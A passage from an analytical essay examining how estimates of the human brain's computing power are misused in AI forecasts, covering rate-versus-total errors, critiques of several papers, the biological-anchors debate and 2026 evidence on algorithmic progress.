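The brain figure, 10^16 FLOP/s, is a rate, while the GPT-3 figure, 10^23 FLOP, is a total. A computer running at 10^16 FLOP/s would perform 10^23 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about four months. (GPT-3's training actually took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which the same computer would perform in about a year.) The "ten million" is therefore a number of seconds, and it looks like a surplus of computing power only because "flops" can mean either a rate or a total.

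The correction reverses the conclusion. Over the 10^9 seconds it takes a person to reach age 32, the same computer would perform 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the total in the question. GPT-3 therefore had about a hundredth of the computation this brain figure implies for growing up, rather than ten million times as much as a brain. The two answers differ by a factor of a billion, which is larger than the millionfold gap between Carlsmith's 10^15 and 10^21.

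Knowing roughly what computers can do helps catch this mistake. The fastest supercomputers reach about 10^18 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, so 10^23 can't be the speed of the machine that trained GPT-3. A single Rubin chip can perform 10^16 FLOP in under three seconds, so 10^16 would be a strangely small total for a brain.

### Computing power that is enough, and computing that takes place

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made a less obvious mistake in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They estimated the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less will exist by 2043. They listed ten things that must happen for this, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%.

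The lowest of the ten probabilities in "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" is 16%, for the cost of running an AGI falling below $25 an hour. Estimating that cost required knowing how much computation an AGI would use, and the paper takes the brain as the best starting point. It describes Carlsmith as estimating "the number of FLOPS of computation being performed in a human brain" and says his four methods converge on a range from 10^15 to 10^21.

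Carlsmith wrote that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not "enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain". Both his numbers are probable upper limits on what the tasks need, not the ends of a range, and neither is a count of the FLOP that take place in a brain. The four methods did not converge, and their results range from about 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

The misreading makes Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own estimate, 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, look more moderate than it is. They point out that it lies within the upper end of Carlsmith's range, but in his table for models with a unit for every neuron, the probability of all values above 10^17 FLOP/s is only 25%.

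The estimate starts with 10^15 to 10^16 and is multiplied by 1,000 and then by 100. The 1,000 is there because Beniaguev's network needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate one real one. The argument for the 100 is that a neuron fires about once a second but could fire a hundred times, so it must compute a hundred times a second whether to fire. The times it doesn't fire therefore count too, just as the 0s in a file count toward its size.

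Neither factor measures computation in a brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that the network predicted recordings from cells in a dish, but it imitated a computer model of a cell, so the factor of 1,000 reflects the computation needed to imitate that model. The factor of 100 applies to firing decisions, which scale with the number of neurons, not synapses. Izhikevich's model needs about 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s to make a thousand firing decisions a second for every neuron in the brain. This adds to the computation for the synapses rather than multiplying it by 100.

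The estimated cost of running an AGI depends heavily on the figure used for the brain's computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that an H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022, delivers about 10^15 useful FLOP/s and would cost $2.50 an hour at scale. At that rate, an AGI would cost $2.50 an hour if it needed 10^15 FLOP/s and $250,000 an hour if it needed 10^20.

The effect on their final probability is much smaller. If we replace the 16% with 100%, the final probability rises from 0.4% to 2.5%. They also gave a 46% chance that the world would build enough chips and power stations, but building enough would be far easier if each AGI needed only one chip. Replacing that 46% with 100% as well brings the final probability to 5.4%. So the "<1%" in their title depends on the brain figure, but their broader claim that it is hard to get above 10% does not. Most of the remaining doubt comes from other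 steps, such as finding a way for AGIs to learn faster than people do (40%).

Even 5.4% may be an overcorrection, because the software that engineers actually find may need far more than 10^15 FLOP/s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give an 80% chance that an AGI will need between 1/10,000 and 10,000 times the computing power they estimate for the brain.

### Performing tasks and having a mind

Carlsmith's definition of task-performance leaves out consciousness and moral status, so his 10^15 FLOP/s is not an estimate of the computing power a conscious being needs.

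*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s to estimate how many "digital minds" there could be by 2050. Shiller describes the figure as Carlsmith's preferred estimate of the computing power needed to "replicate brain-like competence in a brain-like way". This fits Carlsmith's median for a model with a unit for every neuron, but Carlsmith's main conclusion allows any method of replicating that competence.

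This looks like a plain case of confusing task-performance with having a mind, but Shiller's definition mostly avoids the problem. To him, a digital mind is an AI system that shows enough of five traits:

- goals that stay consistent over time
- a stable personality
- the ability to act in a real or virtual environment
- the ability to learn and change
- flexible intelligence

He leaves open whether such systems have experiences. He argues that it is easier to tell which systems appear to matter morally than which actually do, that existing theories of consciousness are hard to apply to machines nobody has designed yet, and that appearances will affect how society reacts either way. All five traits concern what a system does, so an estimate of the computing power needed for task performance is at least the right kind of quantity.

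A reader who takes Shiller's totals as numbers of beings that can suffer confuses the two meanings again. The mistake is easy to make because Shiller scores each kind of system for "mindedness" and uses the scores to judge where concerns about welfare are greatest. A system gets one to three points for each trait, and its score is the square of its total points, divided by 225. A virtual friend with 14 of the 15 points scores 87%. The score measures how many of the traits a system shows and how strongly, so it would be the same even if no system were conscious.

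Shiller also qualifies the brain figure. He notes that brains do no floating point arithmetic and that much of the brain controls the body and movement, so the part that matters for having a mind might need only 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s. He considers current AI models a better guide than any brain. He bases his main numbers on Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023 that needs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s to process 100 tokens a second.

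The choice between the brain and the small model changes the number of digital minds that could run by a factor of about 700. In Shiller's moderate scenario for 2035, a ten-thousandth of the world's AI computing power could run 530 million minds the size of Llama-2 7B, but only 745,000 that need 10^15 FLOP/s each. He separately estimates demand for about 250 million digital minds, based on their likely uses. If each is the size of the small model, there is about twice as much computing power as they need, which supports his conclusion that computing power won't be the main limit.

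With the brain figure, running all 250 million systems at once would take 3.4% of the world's AI computing power, which is more than the 0.001% to 0.1% that Shiller thinks most likely. The real requirement would be lower because most of the systems would be idle most of the time. He expects a virtual friend, for example, to run for six hours a week. But his conclusion is still much less secure with the brain figure than with the small model.

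### A unit of measurement turns into a population

A FLOP/s figure for the brain can also serve as a unit of computing power, as horsepower does for engines. Measuring a computer in this unit doesn't imply that it can do what a brain does. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) defines one "brain-equivalent" as 10^16 FLOP/s and states that this is "not a literal claim" that such computing power reproduces a human mind.

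The paper builds on a scale that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the energy they use. Sharma asks how much AI computing each level could support:

*C* = *f* × *P* × *η*

*P* is the civilisation's total power in watts, *f* is the share of that power it uses for computing, and *η* is the number of FLOP it gets from each joule. Sharma puts *η* at 10^12 for AI hardware in 2026. Dividing *C* by 10^16 gives the number of brain-equivalents.

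Some of the results don't depend on the unit. A civilisation that used all the sunlight reaching its planet, about 10^16 watts, would have 500 times as much power as humanity has now. With the same *f* and *η*, it could do 500 times as much computing, whether we count in FLOP/s or brains.

Other results do depend on the size of the unit. If the same civilisation spent 1% of its power on computing and had ten billion people, each person's share would be 10^16 FLOP/s. Sharma describes this as "roughly one digital mind per inhabitant", but the paper's convention only makes it one unit per inhabitant and leaves open whether a unit is enough for a mind. Each person would have 7,000 units if the unit were Llama-2 7B, while 10,000 people would have to share one if it were 10^20 FLOP/s.

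The table shows the same problem for existing computers. Sharma's estimate of the world's AI computing power in 2024 goes up to about 10^22 FLOP/s, and each row divides that by a different figure.

| What counts as one | FLOP/s | How many in 10^22 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's brain, lower figure | 10^20 | 100 |
| Sharma's reference unit | 10^16 | 1 million |
| The brain figure Shiller takes from Carlsmith | 10^15 | 10 million |
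| Shiller's upper figure for the part of the brain that matters | 10^14 | 100 million |
| Llama-2 7B at 100 tokens a second | 1.4 × 10^12 | 7 billion |

None of these is an estimate of how many AGIs the world could run. To estimate that, we would need to know how many FLOP/s a finished AGI uses, which depends on how engineers build it, and whether there is enough memory for every copy. The brain's FLOP/s can substitute for the AGI's only if there is some reason to expect the two to be similar.

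### Are brains more energy-efficient than computers?

Sharma also treats the brain figure as a measurement. Dividing 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s by the brain's 20 watts gives 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, while AI hardware gets about 10^12. Sharma concludes that brains are roughly 30 to 3,000 times as efficient, and that a 20-watt cortex outperforms several hundred to several thousand watts of AI hardware at the same kind of pattern recognition.

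Sharma's calculation gives the power a computer would need to simulate a brain. If the simulation takes 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a computer that performs 10^12 FLOP per joule would use 1,000 to 100,000 watts. Sharma didn't compare a brain and a computer on any pattern-recognition task, so the calculation doesn't support a claim about those tasks.

If a brain's efficiency is measured as the arithmetic needed to simulate it per joule it uses, the brain becomes more "efficient" whenever someone finds that it is harder to simulate. If imitating neurons turned out to take a hundred times as much arithmetic, the brain's efficiency would rise a hundredfold, though it would still use 20 watts and do exactly what it does now. Efficiency can also be measured by the arithmetic a person does consciously. The brain of someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers in 500 seconds uses 10,000 joules for one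 operation, so by that measure a chip that performs 10^12 operations per joule is 10^16 times as efficient as the brain.

A fair comparison gives a brain and a computer the same job and measures the joules each uses. This doesn't require a FLOP/s figure for the brain, but it works only for jobs that a machine can do. The language model Trinity needs 2.6 × 10^11 FLOP/s to write ten tokens a second. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, that is about a quarter of a watt, or 2.6 watts if it has to write ten times as much to solve a problem. A writer's brain uses 20 watts. So for text that the model can write equally well, the computer may already use less energy, though it reaches this efficiency only when it serves many users at once.

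People who say that brains are far more efficient often compare the energy it takes to train a large model with the 20 watts of a waking brain, which again compares a total with a rate. Sharma estimates that training a leading model in 2026 takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP and 3 × 10^14 joules, or 83 gigawatt-hours. That is about 15,000 times the energy a brain uses in its first 32 years, which is about 2 × 10^10 joules. Comparing the two totals does favour the brain, but a company can run as many copies of the trained model as it has chips for, while every new person has to grow up from the beginning.

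The result also depends on whether evolution counts as part of a brain's training. The model's 3 × 10^26 FLOP is 300 times Cotra's unadjusted figure for a human lifetime, but a tiny fraction of her figure for evolution.

### Why the confusions persist

Estimates confuse these quantities partly because they all have the same unit. If someone adds metres to kilograms, the mistake is obvious. But dividing a chip's FLOP/s by either the FLOP/s needed to simulate a brain or the FLOP/s that would be enough for the brain's tasks gives a number without units, so a reader can't tell from the units which quantity was used.

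Several methods also give about 10^15. The physicist Max Tegmark reached it in 2017 by multiplying neurons, connections and firing rates. In 2019, Drexler looked at the computing that AI programs use and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom give the same figure for simulating populations of neurons, and it is Carlsmith's median for a model with every neuron and synapse. These estimates measure different things, and each has a wide range around it. Because the numbers match, a writer can replace one with another without noticing the mistake.

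Forecasts add to the pressure for a single number. A spreadsheet that calculates the cost of an AGI has one cell for FLOP/s, with no room for a qualification such as "more likely than not enough, given the right software". Shiller acknowledges that he divides computing power by a benchmark because earlier writers did so and he has no better strategy.

Caveats then disappear as writers cite each other, and even within a single paper. Shiller spends several paragraphs explaining why a brain can't really have a FLOP/s figure, but his summary table lists "Human (Full Brain)" at 10^15 without qualification. The table also lists a mouse's brain at 7 × 10^13, though he calculates 10^12 in the text. Sharma gives the range of published brain figures as 10^15 to 10^17 in one section and 10^15 to 10^18 in another.

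Sharma also treats the range as a margin of error. The paper says that the estimates differ because people count different events in the brain, but then describes the spread as a measure of how much we don't know about cognition. Only part of the spread reflects what we don't know, because more research won't make counts of different events agree.

### When a rough figure is good enough

There is a reasonable defence of this roughness. Sharma calls the brain-equivalent a deliberately rough yardstick and claims only that the order of the levels is reliable. Many forecasts also depend on other inputs far more uncertain than the brain figure, so more care with it may not be worth the effort.

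The arithmetic supports this defence in some cases. Suppose that a forecast multiplies several inputs, and that everything except the brain figure is uncertain by four orders of magnitude in either direction. The brain figure is uncertain by one more. If the errors are independent, they combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

√(4² + 1²) ≈ 4.1

Knowing the brain figure perfectly would reduce the total uncertainty only from 4.1 orders of magnitude to 4.

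But this applies only to random errors in the right quantity. Using the wrong quantity shifts the whole forecast in one direction. If someone uses 10^20 when the figure should have been 10^15, the forecast is off by five orders of magnitude, and wide error bars on the other inputs don't correct that.

How much that matters depends on the question. Kurzweil assumed that the price of computing halves every year, so a mistake of five orders of magnitude would move his date by about 17 years. The brain figure enters Cotra's neural network anchors twice, so the same mistake would change the training compute by nine orders of magnitude. The mistake matters most when a conclusion depends on a threshold, such as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's $25 an hour, or when the result is a count of minds, which changes by the same factor as the brain figure. It doesn't matter for a ratio in which the brain figure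 cancels out, like Sharma's factor of 500.

### Questions to ask about a brain figure

- Is it a rate or a total? If it is a total, how many seconds does it cover?
- Is it the least computing power that would do the job, an amount that would be enough, or a count of something that happens in the brain?
- What would the computer have to do: perform the brain's tasks by any method, or run a model of the brain? How detailed a model?
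- Does the figure assume ideal software, or software that engineers could find with the methods of a particular year?
- Does it cover running a finished system, learning during life, or the whole process of producing the system?
- If the author is writing about minds, do they mean behaviour or experience?
- If the author compares the brain with a chip, is the chip's figure a peak or a measured speed, and in what number format? Does the chip have enough memory?
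- Would the conclusion still hold if the figure were 100 times higher or lower?

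## Does a clearly defined brain figure predict what AI needs?

Suppose everyone defined the brain's computing power as the amount that is enough to do its tasks, given the right software, and 10^15 FLOP/s were the correct figure. A forecaster would still have to estimate how much computation engineers will need to train and run a system that does those tasks. People who accept similar figures for the brain disagree about how much the figures help with that estimate.

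### Yudkowsky's case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, thinks they are almost no help. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, set out his case as a long and mostly imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy. He argued that the arrival of human-level AI depends on three things:

- how much computing power people have, which forecasters can plot on a graph
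- how much people know about building minds, which nobody knows how to measure
- how much computing power it takes to build a mind at a given level of knowledge, about which we know almost nothing

A forecaster who knows only the first can't work out a date. A brain figure doesn't supply the third, because evolution produced the brain by methods very unlike the ones we use to build AI.

Yudkowsky's best-known argument compares computing power to electricity. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody uses that figure to predict when AI will arrive or how much electricity it will need, because we know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation in equally different ways, and that comparing their FLOP/s seems more sensible only because we know less about how either turns computation into thought.

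He was confident that someone who really understood minds could build one with fewer FLOP/s than the brain puts to good use. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in half a second can involve only about 100 steps in a row. The brain compensates by doing many things at once. But adding slow processors doesn't speed up a chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before, whereas one fast processor can also do separate jobs in turn. Some tasks should therefore take a brain far more operations than a chip.

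That argument is sound for tasks like long multiplication, but it doesn't show how much of what people do resembles those tasks. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for its computation. This is weaker evidence, because the brain could waste energy on each operation without using more operations than it needs.

If Yudkowsky was right, the computation needed for AI would keep falling as people learned more, and an estimate based on 2020 methods would be too high by an amount nobody could calculate in advance. He also suspected that a language model like GPT-3, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. He gave few dates, though *Biological Anchors*, an earlier account of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten, mentions that he once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030,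 not entirely seriously.

### Karnofsky's upper limit

Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at a claim Cotra hadn't made. She estimated when people could afford to build transformative AI by training a brain-sized network with the methods of 2020, without assuming that anyone would. By then, somebody will probably have built it, either that way or more cheaply, so the date is a kind of upper limit. Karnofsky called it a "soft" limit because the expensive way might not work.

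An upper limit on training compute can inform forecasts even if nobody gets near it. Suppose someone thinks transformative AI takes between 10^26 and 10^41 FLOP of training, with every order of magnitude in that range equally likely. Each has a probability of about 7%. If the upper limit were 10^56, each would have about 3%, and transformative AI in the next few years would seem half as likely.

Karnofsky also answered the argument about 20 watts. He would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, if it had started to see and recognise speech as its power use approached the brain's, and if there were no better measure. All three conditions are roughly true of computation. This seems to me a good answer to the charge that the comparison is arbitrary, but it supports only the claim that more computation helps, not the claim that human-level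 ability begins at the brain's level of computation.

Reading the forecast as a limit is difficult for two reasons. First, Cotra treated her median as a rough central estimate, because she expected other obstacles to cancel out the bias. Second, computation may not be the main obstacle. A reader commenting on Karnofsky's reply objected that nobody knows what data or practice environments would teach a model everything it needs, and Karnofsky agreed that this was among the most compelling objections. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. His median for transformative AI was about 2060.

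### Aircraft and the hardest tasks

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, thought the brain deserved more weight. He argued that the brain's complexity and efficiency don't show that AI will be hard to build, because evolution makes things complex and efficient even when a simple, wasteful design would do. Birds are intricate, but inventors solved the remaining problems of flight soon after they had engines as powerful for their weight as a bird. If computation matters to AI as engine power did to flight, the milestone to watch is training a brain-sized network for the equivalent of a human lifetime, which takes about 10^24 FLOP, and capable AI should follow soon after.

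Flight is only one case, and Cotra's examples of cameras and solar panels suggest that human designs often start at a disadvantage. An aircraft also does only part of what a bird does. It can carry far more weight, but it can't land on a twig or heal a broken wing. By analogy, we should expect machines to beat people at some jobs well before they can do others.

Christiano's argument sets a lower limit on the computing power AI needs, while Karnofsky's sets an upper one. Christiano thinks the brain probably does at least one of its many tasks with an efficiency within a factor of 10 or 100 of the best possible. If the brain's figure is 10^15, a machine that matched people at everything would need at least 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s, however well it was designed. Yudkowsky doubted that the brain's software is even 1% efficient. They could both be right, because Christiano's argument requires only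 one task that the brain does efficiently, while Yudkowsky was thinking of general intelligence as a whole.

### What models do in 2026

AI systems can now do long and difficult intellectual work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled programmer, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists this length as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The uncertainty range for the last figure is 5 to 66 hours. By May the record was 16 hours, or two working days.

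Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* how it had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when a new model began to solve them one after another. The problems included questions that staff who used to work in mathematics had long thought about.

These abilities are uneven. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objects that METR's figure covers only software and that a 50% success rate is a low standard. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths than the tests do. But if a model has completed a task, the computation it used was enough for that task.

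We can compare the total computation a brain performs with the total used to run a model. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP in 16 hours. Companies don't publish the size of their best models, so suppose that one uses 10^12 weights for each token, which takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP. It would match the brain's total after processing 29 million tokens, about as much text as 200 novels. If a model finishes the job with fewer tokens, then less computation than the brain figure is enough for that job.

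This doesn't refute Christiano, because at ten tokens a second the same model would need 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is within his lower limit. The smaller Trinity model needs only 2.6 × 10^11 FLOP/s, but it doesn't match people at everything, so his limit doesn't apply to it.

Sharma's figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for training a leading model in 2026 is 300 times Kokotajlo's milestone. GPT-3 used about a third of that milestone in 2020, when it could write paragraphs but not reliable programs. Six years later, models solve open problems in mathematics. Kokotajlo's comparison has therefore held up fairly well, although "soon after" is too vague to test properly, and nobody has yet built AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast.

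### Why the 2020 forecast was too late

Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast on Astral Codex Ten in 2026. He drew on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecast's inputs with Epoch AI's data. Crox was assessing Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research and moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

The comparison uses "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a company doubles its computation and its algorithms now need half as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown fourfold. The table gives the growth per year. The 2.8 is the expected total divided by the expected algorithmic progress.

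| | Cotra and Davidson expected | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for training | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Growth of 3.6 times a year compounds to a factor of about 2,200 over six years, while 10.7 times a year compounds to 1.5 million. Algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the difference, measured in orders of magnitude.

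Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match the 2012 network AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

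Christiano gave a similar example from chess in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. With modern software, someone could have won the 1995 computer chess championship while spending about a fiftieth as much on computation as the winner did. With modern hardware and the old software, they could have won while spending far less than a thousandth as much. Measured by the cost of winning in 1995, hardware improved much more than software. But almost no amount of computation would have been enough to bring the 1995 software up to the level of 2015, so software matters enormously when the goal is to play at that later level.

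Yudkowsky had already raised the problem in 2021, and later data support him. He argued that if algorithms become twice as efficient every two or three years, the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI of 2021 with about 50 times the computation. He found this absurd because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to train networks with several layers.

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the median date moved to 2030. Alexander remarks that this matches what people now expect. This agreement is weak support for the model, because Crox chose the correction after seeing five years of data, and people's expectations rest on much the same data. Yudkowsky had warned that someone looking back can always find a trend that fits. Still, Crox replaced inputs that had turned out wrong with measured ones, rather than picking values that gave an early date.

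Yudkowsky was less accurate about how progress would happen. Alexander finds no change since 2020 on the scale that Yudkowsky seemed to expect, and thinks AI has mostly improved along measurable trends. The guess that models like GPT-3 would stop improving has a mixed record. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's models improved little at predicting text in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that most of the progress came from later stages of training. In 2026 they began to improve quickly at prediction again. Nobody has trained the brain-sized copy of GPT-3 that Yudkowsky described, so the exact claim is untested.

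### Did the choice of anchor matter?

Alexander also claims that the choice among Cotra's anchors hardly mattered. He argues that the highest and lowest cancel out, so keeping only the middle one barely changes the result. Differences between anchors also matter less when effective compute grows exponentially.

To check this, we can compare current training with each anchor. Cotra's medians assume the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms have become 3.0 times as efficient each year since then, they are now about 730 times as efficient, and a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to about 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The last two columns show how long it would take to reach each anchor from that level at a constant rate of growth.

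| Anchor | Cotra's median, FLOP | Multiple of 2026 training | Years at 10.7 times a year | Years at 3.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 1/20 | passed | passed |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 50 | 2 | 3 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 14,000 | 4 | 7 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 140,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 5 × 10^8 | 8 | 16 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 5 × 10^11 | 11 | 21 |

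The medium horizon alone gives about 2031, close to the corrected model's 2030, so Alexander is right about the combined median. The anchors still matter to anyone who favors one of them. Even at the faster rate, the short horizon and evolution anchors give dates nine years apart, and the true gap is probably larger. Reaching the evolution anchor in 11 years would require the computation itself to grow about two-million-fold, which nobody could pay for at close to current prices.

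Other inputs could move the date much further. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's best guess as 2050, and her alternatives as 2040 with aggressive assumptions and 2090 with conservative ones.

The brain figure matters less than it used to because the compute available for training is growing faster. In the neural network anchors, a tenfold error in the brain's FLOP/s changes the training compute required about 63-fold. That moves the forecast date by a little over three years if available compute grows 3.6-fold a year, but by less than two if it grows 10.7-fold.

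Alexander rules out the short-horizon anchor because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and haven't transformed the world, but this mistakenly treats two different horizons as the same. METR's horizon is the length of a task a model can do, while Cotra's is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model was an improvement. A model that learned mostly by predicting one token at a time can do a task that takes a person hours. The short-horizon anchor also requires about 50 times as much compute as current training runs, so no run has been large enough to test it.

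### Why the requirement needs a date

A requirement for AI changes as methods improve, even if the task and the brain stay the same. Volunteers in a project called the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard on the same type of hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps. Someone who asked how much computing time this task "needs" would have got an answer more than 20 times too high after about two years. (Some of the gain came from using the hardware better, so the number of FLOP may have fallen by less.)

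If better algorithms cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 3.0 each year, a system that would have taken 10^30 FLOP to train with the algorithms of 2020 would take about 1.4 × 10^27 with those of 2026. A training requirement therefore has to specify the year of the algorithms used. An estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't include a year, so any conversion from it to training compute depends on the year of the methods assumed.

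Even a dated figure makes sense only over a range in which both the old and the new methods work. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher, asked in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay what it means to express a future system's needs in 2020 FLOP if the old algorithms stop improving at some point. No amount of computation would make ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple rules, as good as GPT-3.

The rate of improvement may also be changing. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91 on OpenAI's test. If that figure uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, GPT-4's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among *e*^0.91 ≈ 2.5 equally likely tokens.

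Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures OpenAI published for 13 models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The model that began solving open mathematical problems had a loss of about 0.76. Reaching that loss from GPT-4's level would have taken almost seven years at the old rate, compared with one year at the new rate.

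The data don't separate better algorithms from more computation, so they don't show that the requirement is falling seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the research. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast rate is partly due to catching up and may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

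Loss also doesn't reflect much of what makes models capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

Separate evidence from Anthropic suggests a smaller acceleration. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast this year on certain tasks, and that about 80% of the speed-up could come from using AI in research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's range for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times.

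The figure of 3.0 times a year for algorithms comes from data up to 2025, so it should be dated too. If the pace of algorithmic progress alone doubled, efficiency would grow 9-fold a year instead of 3-fold, and effective compute would grow about 32-fold. The medium-horizon anchor would then be a little over three years away instead of five, even if estimates of the brain's computing power stayed the same.
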